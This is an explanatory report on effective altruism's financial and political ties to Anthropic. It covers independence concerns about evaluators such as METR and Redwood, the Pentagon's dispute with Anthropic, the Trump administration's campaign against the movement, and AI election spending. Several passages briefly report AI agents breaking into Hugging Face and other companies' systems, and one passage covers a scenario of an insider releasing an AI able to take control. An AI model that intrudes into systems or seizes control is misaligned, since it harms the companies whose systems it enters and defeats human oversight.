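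The $40 billion should not be counted as money for effective altruism either. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, most of it to causes outside the movement's focus. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might help workers who lose out to AI, or give money directly to groups of people. The first $500,000 of a separate $50 million commitment went to a food bank, two organisations that help homeless people and a firefighters' toy programme, all in the San Francisco area. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that at least one founder would soon donate to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children.

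There is some evidence, though weaker, that AI workers favour the movement's causes. Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient's farm animal work, says donors tied to the AI industry gave about $40 million to help farmed animals in the first seven months of 2026. He and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had been holding dinners on the subject at AI companies. Bollard has an interest in showing that support is growing, but $40 million is a lot for such a small field.

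If Anthropic's share price halved and its founders gave only a tenth of their pledged money to AI safety, the field would receive $5.6 billion, about sixteen times what Coefficient committed to it in 2025. Groups that are supposed to check Anthropic's work could end up getting most of their money from its founders.

### Whether evaluators depend on Anthropic's share price

Some critics think this has already happened. In September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass, who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), published what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances and asked Congress to investigate. His main target was METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and how dangerous advanced AI models are. He wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". His argument has four steps:

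1. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, owns a large stake in Anthropic.
2. Good Ventures pays for the organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models.
3. Those organisations will have more money if Anthropic's shares rise.
4. Nobody can therefore trust them to judge Anthropic independently.

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, but the stake's current owner is less clear. A spokesperson told *The New York Times* that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved it to an unnamed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally. Bass says the nonprofit is Good Ventures and that the stake makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. If he is right, the transfer moved the conflict of interest from the couple to their foundation.

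Bass also claimed that the stake had grown from $500 million in early 2025 to over $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. This is plausible, because investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion by the time it filed for its IPO in June 2026, as Fiegerman (2026) reported. That 15.7-fold increase would have turned $500 million into about $7.8 billion. The true figure was probably somewhat lower, because each new issue of shares reduced existing holders' fractions of the company.

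A tax return could confirm the stake's starting value but not the $7.7 billion figure. American foundations report the value of their investments at the end of the tax year and file months later, so no return available in September 2026 would have shown a value from that summer. The $7.7 billion figure is almost certainly an estimate based on the company's valuation. At the offering price, the same stake would be worth nearly $11 billion.

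The claim that Good Ventures pays for the evaluators is true of some but doubtful for others. Redwood Research relies heavily on Coefficient, which has promised it more than $70 million over two years. METR is a weaker example. Its largest early grant, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from many philanthropists. METR has long said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Some of its donors may well own Anthropic shares, but that is a much weaker tie than being paid by the company.

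Evaluators whose funders hold Anthropic shares can lose money when their findings hurt the company. Suppose Anthropic shares make up half of a funder's wealth, and a damaging evaluation lowers their price by 10%. The funder would then be 5% poorer, and if it reduced every grant in proportion, Redwood would lose about $1.75 million of its $35 million a year. That is a real incentive to withhold bad findings, but an evaluator caught hiding a danger would probably lose much more, including its reason to exist. The incentive would be far stronger if a report could destroy the company, because the funder would lose half its wealth at once.

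Bass's conclusion goes further than his evidence. METR has publicly questioned the methodology of a risk report, which an organisation determined to protect Anthropic's share price would not have done. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers this episode alongside other disputes about the company. Redwood's best-known investigation is less useful as evidence. OpenAI brought Redwood in after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a harsh report on OpenAI would not harm Anthropic.

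A more careful version of the argument came from within effective altruism in early 2026. Its author compared AI evaluators to a research institute that depends on a drug company's money. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute gradually loses its ability to say that a drug doesn't work. This can happen without threats because donors prefer some kinds of work to others, and groups that help Anthropic improve its safety tests will appeal to its employees more than groups that want the company to stop. The argument seems right, and evaluators' good conduct so far only partly answers it, since most of the new money hasn't arrived yet.

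Evaluators also need Anthropic's permission to examine its models, which no donor can supply. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. That access should help them find problems, but Anthropic could withdraw it to punish an unwelcome report, which would affect evaluators more directly than a change in its share price. A law requiring access would help prevent this. The financial problem has a simpler remedy. If a foundation sold its Anthropic shares, its budget would no longer depend on their price.

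### Safety advocates against the company

Some of the loudest warnings about AI are now about Anthropic, although Bass treats such warnings as advertising for the company. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build ever more powerful AI. One of them was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed".

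These critics are mostly individuals, several of whom had to leave a company before they spoke, whereas the complaint against effective altruism concerns its institutions. On the day of the IPO, Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies, and too willing to hand the future to AI, to lead the opposition. Some effective altruists agree that the ties are close. One was shocked that people discussing the IPO had focused on how quickly to spend the money rather than on conflicts of interest, and complained that effective altruists and AI employees live in the same group houses and go to the same parties.

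Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, raises a more philosophical worry in his essay for AI Frontiers. He argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing, no matter whose it is. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than people do, this view would favour giving them most of the world's resources. He cites a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom that considers a compromise in which such AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest.

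Hendrycks warns that a utilitarian might risk human extinction to keep a future full of happy AIs possible. If voters chose to keep humans in charge of everything, an employee who thought this a terrible waste might release an AI that could take control. The arithmetic resembles Bankman-Fried's bet. If the AI future were worth 10,000 times as much as one that humans run, a strict maximiser would trade a certain human future for a 1% chance of the AI one, because that chance would have 100 times the expected value. Hendrycks calls this an "insider threat" and wants the government to block it.

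Hendrycks's argument about total utilitarianism is sound, and many philosophers regard this kind of result as a reason to reject the theory. His argument about Anthropic is much weaker. He lists marriages, a shared house and former jobs, but quotes nobody at the company who would accept such a trade, and he concedes that perhaps none of them would. He also cites one researcher's guess that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, but that figure covers the whole industry, in which effective altruists are a small group.

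Effective altruists replied that Hendrycks had rejected impartiality mainly because he disliked its conclusions. They objected that his alternative, which gives more weight to people one is more closely connected to, might also excuse favouring one's own sex or race.

### The case for working inside

Anthropic tells its critics that a careful company at the front of the industry can change how the others behave. A spokesperson told Nolan that it wants "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be safe. The founders also argued in 2022 that researchers can study the dangers of the most advanced models only if they have them. Dario Amodei added at the time that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead of other developers or stir up excitement about giant models.

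The company's conduct has become harder to reconcile with that last promise. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as a plan built around recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get there. The filing mentions the risk of extinction, but he thinks it plays that risk down. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped what many readers had taken for a commitment to pause under certain conditions. It argued that stopping alone would give the lead to less responsible companies. That may be true, but the company could make the same argument at every later stage, so the argument can't be used to decide when to stop.

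The argument for working at Anthropic is easier to defend than the argument for the company. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) thought that somebody would decide what character Claude has, and that he could help them decide well. He did not claim that Anthropic had an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people. If Anthropic will train the model with or without him, his contribution should be compared with that of whoever would otherwise have taken the job. But the same reasoning justified Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, and outsiders still can't tell what that seat achieved.

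Carlsmith accepted Anthropic shares as part of his pay. He wrote that he would try to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, but admitted that some risk of distorted judgement would remain. One reader asked why he would take shares at all, when his work could lead him to conclude that releasing a model was unsafe. This reasonable question applies to every safety researcher at the company. An employee who has pledged most of their shares to charity stands to gain less personally, but may worry that a lower share price would leave less money for bed nets or safety research.

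The effective altruist who compared evaluators to drug researchers also made predictions to test the worry by 2031. The author expects money from Anthropic shares to supply more than 40% of AI-safety nonprofits' funding, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies to grow more slowly than the rest of the field. The author will admit being wrong if most of the funding instead comes from outside the industry and evaluators' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

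## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism

Trump officials and their allies repeatedly attacked effective altruism from late 2025, most heavily in mid-September 2026, just after the heads of the largest AI companies had called for slower development. They accused the movement of spreading panic about AI, handicapping the United States against China and caring more about foreigners, animals and machines than about Americans. The campaign was nearly all verbal. The government's one severe measure in these months was against Anthropic, in a dispute over a military contract.

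### From "regulatory capture" to a billion-dollar plot

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, began the quarrel in October 2025. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had published an essay about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state AI laws.

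A month later, Sacks attacked the movement's donors. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported his argument that Americans distrust AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had put $1 billion into propaganda. "Doomer" is a hostile label for people who think advanced AI may cause catastrophe. The figure came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose estimate two years earlier had been half as large. Sacks counted the whole sum as propaganda, although much of it pays for technical research.

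His evidence that the publicity had worked was a survey in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm. The same survey, by the polling company Ipsos, found similar shares in Canada (40%) and the Netherlands (36%), which American propaganda does not explain well. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular newsletter about effective altruism, also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy said that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and expected enormous benefits from the technology.

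Conservatives who wanted rules for AI faced the same accusation. Amy Kremer, a long-time Trump supporter, runs Humans First, a group that published a letter calling for careful regulation. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (May 2026) asked whether she was the "witting or unwitting" conservative face of a movement launched by effective altruists. Sacks called the group's campaign a "censorship power play". Reporters can fairly ask who started Humans First, but anyone who assumes that effective altruists have duped every conservative worried about AI cannot recognize conservatives' own concerns.

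### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's attack on effective altruism arose from a contract negotiation. Anthropic had a $200 million deal to build its Claude models into the Pentagon's operations, and it was then the only AI company with access to the government's classified systems, according to Public Notice, a newsletter hostile to Trump. Anthropic wanted to rule out the models' use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being allowed every lawful use. Fortune (2026) reported that Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree. If it refused, he could label it a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for companies from hostile countries, such as China's Huawei.

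Anthropic refused. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon's top technology official then called Dario Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", and Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's tools, a move the Council considers legally dubious. Shortly after the deadline, Hegseth wrote on X that he would make the designation and that military contractors could no longer do business with Anthropic. In the same post, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism and mocked its terms of service as "defective altruism".

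Hegseth's post dates from 27 February 2026, since Anthropic answered it the same day in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). Peacock (2026) had copied the post to the EA Forum by 22:33, in *Pete Hegseth declares Anthropic a supply-chain risk*, about half an hour after the deadline if the forum's clock showed universal time. Forlini quoted Hegseth in September without giving a date, directly after the Pentagon's new slogan against the movement, so a reader could easily take the two for a single outburst although they were more than six months apart.

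The terms that angered Hegseth owe little to effective altruism. Many people who have never heard of the movement dislike government spying, and Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that funds the military, called Anthropic's limits "commonsense policies" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026). Nor were Anthropic's leaders hiding behind the movement, since they had publicly declined the label. Hegseth had a serious argument that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out, but he could have made it without mentioning philosophy. A supplier can also decline to sell, and the Pentagon was free to buy from another company.

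### A week in September

By mid-September 2026, AI agents had broken into several outside companies' systems, and Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had called for slower AI development. Trump responded on 14 September by telling Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, that "the robots will not be taking over" and that "the whole thing is a hoax", as Scribner reported. On social media, he grouped fears about AI with "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

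The same day, the Pentagon's X account for its chief technology officer, Under Secretary Emil Michael, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the United States would stay "AI DOMINANT". Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, warned that rules from what he again called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" would handicap American companies.

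The next day, the Fox News article *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026) relayed critics' claims that Moskovitz's network was behind a coordinated effort to shape AI policy. On Thursday, the Semafor exclusive *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the administration as running a meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy.

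Effective altruism was an unlikely source of that week's warnings. Of the four executives, only Amodei has close connections to the movement. Altman is especially unlikely to take instructions from it. He lost his job for five days in 2023 when he was fired by a board that included two directors with ties to the movement. Blaming a philosophy let officials dismiss the warnings, which came from the industry's most powerful men, without discussing the break-ins that had prompted them.

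Some of the online hostility may have been paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November, found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Marc Andreessen. Most of the payments are inferred, and Model Republic's publisher, the Midas Project, campaigns against AI companies' conduct. The findings don't link the payments to the Pentagon's post.

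### The memo

The following week, a memo about effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained it for Axios and reported, in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, that its author was a Trump political adviser who does not work for the White House. The memo shows what one of Trump's allies wanted him to believe, and officials thought it worth passing around, but it is not a statement of policy. People have since called it a White House memo, which gives it too much authority.

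The author presents the movement as a cultish fringe and places Dario Amodei at its foundation. Some of the claims have a real basis.

| Claim in the memo | Assessment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" | Partly accurate | The movement's donors pay for much of the AI-safety field, and its career advisers steered people into it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others were worrying about AI before the movement had a name. |
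| The Amodeis helped to build the movement's network | Distorted | Dario Amodei was an early donor, wrote for GiveWell's blog and advised Open Philanthropy. Other people founded GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and CEA. |
| Family and professional ties form an "Anthropic knot" | Accurate about the ties | Marriages, early investors and former trustees do connect the company to the movement. They don't show that the movement controls it. |
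| "Foreigners over citizens" | Distorted | Most of the movement's health money goes abroad because it saves more lives per dollar there. A foreigner's life counts as much as an American's, not more. |
| "Shrimp over families" | Mostly false | A few donors fund shrimp welfare. Good Ventures, the largest donor, gave it up in 2024. |
| "Future hypothetical people over the living" | True of some members | Highly engaged respondents to the EA Survey would give more to longtermist causes than to people alive now. Less engaged respondents would do the opposite. |
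| "Possible machine minds over Americans" | Unsupported | Research on whether AI systems could have experiences is a tiny field, and for a time the movement's largest donor would not fund it. |

Contrary to the line about foreigners, GiveWell's method does not favour people abroad on principle. If a programme in Ohio could save a life for $4,000 and one in Chad needed $5,000, the method would favour Ohio. The money goes abroad because programmes that save lives so cheaply are rare in a country that already pays for clean water and malaria control.

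The shrimp line stings because it has some basis in fact. Some effective altruists, including Adelstein, have argued that a dollar can do more good for farmed shrimp than for people, since inexpensive changes to how farms kill shrimp affect enormous numbers of them. The argument depends on how much shrimp can feel, which nobody knows. Donors who accept it can still love their children, and it is a minority view even within the movement.

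The memo also lists abortion and veganism, and mentions Sam Bankman-Fried. Curi and Caputo note that it does not tie these moral questions directly to Amodei, or connect them to Bankman-Fried. Effective altruism has no position on abortion. The list makes it easy for a conservative reader to find something repellent and hold it against Amodei. Axios imprecisely describes Open Philanthropy, which Daniela Amodei's husband used to run, as dedicated to AI safety, though it also spent heavily on global health and farm animals.

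### Motives

In public, officials mostly argue that China may take the lead in a technology with great military value if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not. This is a serious argument, and Anthropic itself used a version of it when it loosened its safety policy. But the administration has not applied it consistently. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, although a shortage of advanced chips is one of the main things holding Chinese developers back. Many AI-safety advocates wanted tighter controls on those sales. Some of the influencers Model Republic identified were promoting chip sales to China.

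Forlini reports two further motives. The administration wants to prevent AI regulation, and it fears that a slowdown could bring down a stock market lifted by AI companies' shares. On this reading, officials attack effective altruism to discredit a much wider anxiety about AI before Congress legislates in response.

Curi and Caputo's sources describe more personal objections. They say Trump's surrogates consider Amodei an easy target because of his politics, and that people around the president think Anthropic employs too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting with Trump, officials advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for him. The sources are anonymous and some may have been passing on gossip, but the remarks fit the tone of the memo.

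The memo appeared about six weeks before the midterm elections. Most of Trump's own voters see some risk in AI, so attacking caution about it seems a strange way to appeal to them. The memo makes more sense as an attempt to link that caution to people Republican voters would dislike. Republicans are not alone in disliking the movement. A Democratic donor, who had a financial interest as an investor in an AI company, told Axios that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous".

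### Family, nation and strangers

The phrase "Americanism, not effective altruism" condenses an old moral argument that conservatives have made far better elsewhere. One example is an essay first published in the magazine *Compact* and reprinted in July by Pirate Wires (2026). It begins with a parent who cares more about a daughter's smile than a stranger's, and argues that people's obligations grow out of their lives in particular places among particular people. According to the essay, effective altruists treat the preference for one's own as an evolutionary defect, and a philosophy that gives every sentient being the same claim therefore cannot account for what makes a civilisation worth preserving.

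The underlying idea is that some duties come from relationships and do not depend on how much good they produce. A father who can save either his daughter or two strangers does nothing wrong if he saves his daughter. The philosopher Bernard Williams went further, arguing that a man who stops to check whether morality permits him to save his wife has "one thought too many". Fellow citizens have a weaker tie of the same kind, because they live under the same laws, pay for one another's schools and may have to fight for one another. If people learned to regard all such ties as bias, they might lose the habits of loyalty that make them willing to sacrifice for anyone, including strangers.

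Vice President JD Vance made a Christian version of the argument in January 2025, when he appealed to the *ordo amoris*, the medieval doctrine that love has a proper order and begins with those closest. Pope Francis answered in a letter to American bishops that the true order of love is found in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helped a stranger.

Governments have the clearest special duties to their own citizens. Officials spend money they have taken from citizens and hold on their behalf, so the Pentagon ought to put Americans' safety first, and few effective altruists would deny it. A private donor who earns $100,000 and keeps the Giving What We Can pledge gives away $10,000, enough to save about two lives by GiveWell's estimates, and has $90,000 left for taxes, family and everything else. A conservative might say the $10,000 belongs in the donor's own town, but the duty to one's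 town would have to be very strong to outweigh two children's lives. The conservative argument is stronger against the strict total utilitarians Dan Hendrycks worries about, who might be as willing to sacrifice a nation as to sacrifice humanity.

Peter Singer replied to the administration on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer, 2026). He repeated his example of a child drowning in a pond and wrote that GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, at about $4,100 per life. He contrasted this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which, according to research he cites, have probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also wrote that effective altruists had warned a decade ago that AI might not do what people wanted, and that the recent break-ins by AI agents had confirmed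 their warning. He added that he is not an "AI doomer".

This is a good answer to "shrimp over families", but it barely addresses the argument about special duties. A conservative can pull the child out of the pond and still deny that a stranger overseas has an equal claim. Singer had dealt with that objection more directly in his 2002 book *One World*, where he argued that parents may favour their own children because children do better with parents who love them specially. He concluded that partiality within families passes an impartial test, while favouring compatriots over much poorer foreigners mostly fails it. His argument will persuade readers who think partiality needs an impartial justification, but Williams and the conservatives reject that premise.

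Singer also wrote, as praise, that effective altruists had inspired the leaders of AI companies to call for slower development. That statement could also support the memo's claim of a "pipeline".

### What the government did

Hegseth's designation and Trump's ban used state power against Anthropic after it refused contract terms, and they threatened a large part of its business. Hegseth's post used effective altruism as an insult, but neither measure applied to a charity, a grantmaker or a research group.

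Effective altruist charities had more reason to worry about their tax status. On 27 August 2026 the *New York Post* reported that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning nonprofits and aimed to finish much of the work before the midterms. A letter of protest from senators on the Senate Finance Committee website (2026) lists the reported targets, including George Soros's Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. None of these belongs to the effective altruism movement. The senators pointed out that federal law forbids senior officials to request an audit of a particular taxpayer and punishes wilful violations with up to five years in prison.

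Republicans in Congress investigated many nonprofits. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which tracks these inquiries, had counted at least eight subpoenas to nonprofits since the start of 2025 when it updated its guide in October 2026 (ICNL, 2025). The targets on its list include an environmental group that trains judges and the lawyer for ActBlue, which processes donations to Democrats.

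The nearest thing to an inquiry into AI advocacy was a letter, published in July 2026 by the Office of Representative Gooden (2026), asking the Justice Department to look into foreign-linked groups that lobby on AI. It asked in particular about money connected to hostile governments and about the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who act for foreign interests to register. Some AI-safety donors are foreigners, notably Jaan Tallinn, but he is a private citizen of Estonia, an American ally. A gift from abroad also does not make its recipient a foreign agent unless the recipient acts at the donor's direction or request.

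As of early December 2026, no subpoena, prosecution, tax measure or cancelled contract aimed at an effective altruist organisation was publicly known. (OpenAI issued the subpoenas that several AI-safety groups received in 2025, as part of its litigation with Elon Musk.) A tax audit would be harder to detect than a subpoena or a cancelled contract, because audits are confidential and a charity may prefer not to announce one. Republican committee chairs will lose their subpoena power in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses, but the Treasury and the Justice Department can open investigations without Congress.

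### Whether the campaign changed opinion

Forlini wrote that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, and cited *Politico*'s poll, in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that the polling company Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for the poll between 13 and 15 September. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The total was 70% among people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Of all respondents, 48% wanted AI development paused and 31% wanted it to continue.

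These figures can't show that the campaign backfired. Public First polled people from the day before the Pentagon's post to the day after it, so many respondents had probably answered before they could have seen it. The poll also measured opinion only once, and showing growth would require an earlier poll that asked the same question. In the same few days, the public heard the executives' warnings and the news of AI agents breaking into companies. Either could have alarmed people more than a slogan about effective altruism, which most of them had never heard of.

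Differences in wording make it hard to compare this result with other polls. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported on a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, in which 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. The gap between 27% and 63% is largely due to asking about "likely" rather than "at least a moderate risk". Only 6% of Jain's voters ranked AI among their two most important issues, so people who tell a pollster that extinction is likely may not vote on that basis.

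Public unease about AI was high before September and stayed high afterwards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans' views of AI were growing more negative. In an earlier survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 65% of respondents, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll found that 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% thought AI was moving too fast and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. None of this suggests that the campaign reduced public unease, though nobody can say what people would have thought without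 it.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides the best evidence of change over time. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Republican leaders' enthusiasm for AI may have kept conservatives' concern from rising, or liberals may have become more suspicious of a technology Trump was promoting. But most of the three years came before the Pentagon's post. To isolate the effect of the attacks, a researcher would have to show them to a random half of a sample and compare the two halves, as Hoes and Gilardi did with headlines about extinction.

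The administration's attacks do not seem to have deterred investors. In September, Curi and Caputo called the attacks a worrying prospect for anyone planning to buy Anthropic's shares, but eight weeks later the company held the largest share offering in history.

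## Election spending from the 2022 Oregon primary to the 2026 midterms

Donors with ties to effective altruism have twice spent heavily on American elections. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $11 million supporting Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist who ran for Congress in Oregon and lost badly. In 2026 Anthropic and some of its staff helped fund groups that backed candidates who wanted stricter AI rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in the company funded a rival network that wanted lighter rules.

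Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. They report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) what they spend for or against each candidate, so these totals are public even when the original donors are not known.

### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

Flynn had researched AI policy at Oxford and Georgetown, but he ran on preventing pandemics. His campaign manager, Avital Balwit, told Willamette Week (2022), a Portland newspaper, that Congress needed people with that expertise. Balwit later worked at Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Nine Democrats ran for the seat, which was new and covered Salem and the suburbs south-west of Portland.

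Bankman-Fried's super PAC, Protect Our Future, spent $11.4 million to support Flynn, which Willamette Week called a record for one PAC backing one candidate in a House primary. A second super PAC, Justice Unites Us, said it existed to support Asian Americans in politics, but its only spending at that point was $846,000 for Flynn, who is white. Protect Our Future had supplied the money, but reporting rules let Justice Unites Us withhold the source until after the vote.

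House Majority PAC, a group close to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, then supported Flynn's campaign with nearly $1 million, although such groups usually stay out of primaries. Six of his rivals condemned the decision as "unprecedented and inappropriate" in a joint statement (OPB, 2022). One of them, the state representative Andrea Salinas, called it "a slap in the face". Another, the engineer Matt West, complained to the FEC that Flynn and Bankman-Fried were illegally coordinating. Flynn's spokesman replied that the two had never met (Michigan Public, 2022).

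Flynn was a poor fit for a campaign that depended on local trust. He had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections, had never tried to meet the mayor of Salem and had alienated environmentalists. His opponents objected that outsiders were backing a man with less government experience than four women in the race, three of them women of colour. In the last days, Protect Our Future paid $813,000 for an advertisement against Salinas, its first attack in the six races it had entered, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto Billionaire’s Super PAC Goes Negative in Final Days* (2022).

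Salinas won with 38% of the vote in the next day's count, and Flynn came second with 19%. Spending on his behalf totaled about $14 million, or more than $1,200 per vote. The money probably helped him at first, since few unknown candidates finish second in a field of nine. But it also drew reporters' and rivals' attention away from pandemics and toward the spending itself, a problem that more advertising could not fix.

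After the defeat, effective altruists disagreed about whether the attempt had been a mistake. Many had given Flynn the legal maximum of $2,900 each. A supporter of Salinas wrote on the EA Forum that these gifts and the PAC's advertisements had forced her side to spend money it then needed against a Republican. Salinas won that contest by about two and a half points, and one forum member argued that Flynn would probably have lost it. If so, backing him also risked losing a winnable seat. FTX's collapse that November left the donor unable to try again.

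### Two networks in 2026

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments. Marc Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave at least $25 million. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It says it supports regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead.

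Public First began a few months later as a counterweight, led by former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is tied to three super PACs. By the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

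Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence any candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's headline nevertheless called the first gift a pledge "to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety".

The headline was wrong about the terms of the gift, but a gift restricted to education can still free other money for elections. Suppose a group has $20 million from other donors and plans to spend half on education and half on elections. If it then receives $20 million for education only, it can pay for all its planned education with the new money and spend the original $20 million on elections without breaking the terms of the gift. The gift also gives the group more legal room to do this, because a nonprofit of this type may take part in elections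 only if that is not its primary activity. It is not publicly known whether Public First moved money in this way.

Some contributions went directly to elections. Dario Amodei gave Public First's side $1 million, and several Anthropic researchers gave to its super PACs. A smaller group called Dream NYC raised money from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. In April Anthropic set up AnthroPAC, an ordinary political action committee that employees fund voluntarily, up to a legal limit of $5,000 each per year. These contributions are tied to Anthropic, but probably only some of the donors are effective altruists. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its other money came from the movement.

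| | Industry-backed groups | Pro-safety groups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Anthropic, with $40 million that may not go to elections |
| Spending for or against candidates, to 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |
| Spending on Alex Bores in New York | About $8.2 million against | About $13 million to $15 million in favour |

The totals in the second row are from *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), which draws on FEC filings. Other counts differ. Molly White's newsletter, *Citation Needed*, which also tracks the filings, puts spending by Leading the Future's network alone at $37.6 million. The pro-safety groups spent more on either count, contrary to the usual picture of a few worried researchers opposing a wealthy industry. However, Gage's pro-safety total includes groups that teachers' unions and Democratic donors support, and those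 groups have little connection to effective altruism.

### Alex Bores in New York

The largest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former computer engineer, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target. By February 2026 it had spent $1.1 million against him, and Public First's Democratic arm had spent $450,000 in response, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

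Both sides then spent far more. By mid-June the attacks on Bores had cost $7.6 million, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent over $10 million supporting him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026).

Bores had links to people and groups around effective altruism. Posts on LessWrong had asked readers to donate to him, and Anthropic's money helped fund the groups that defended him. His opponents could present him as the candidate of one AI company and its allies, even though the RAISE Act also applies to that company.

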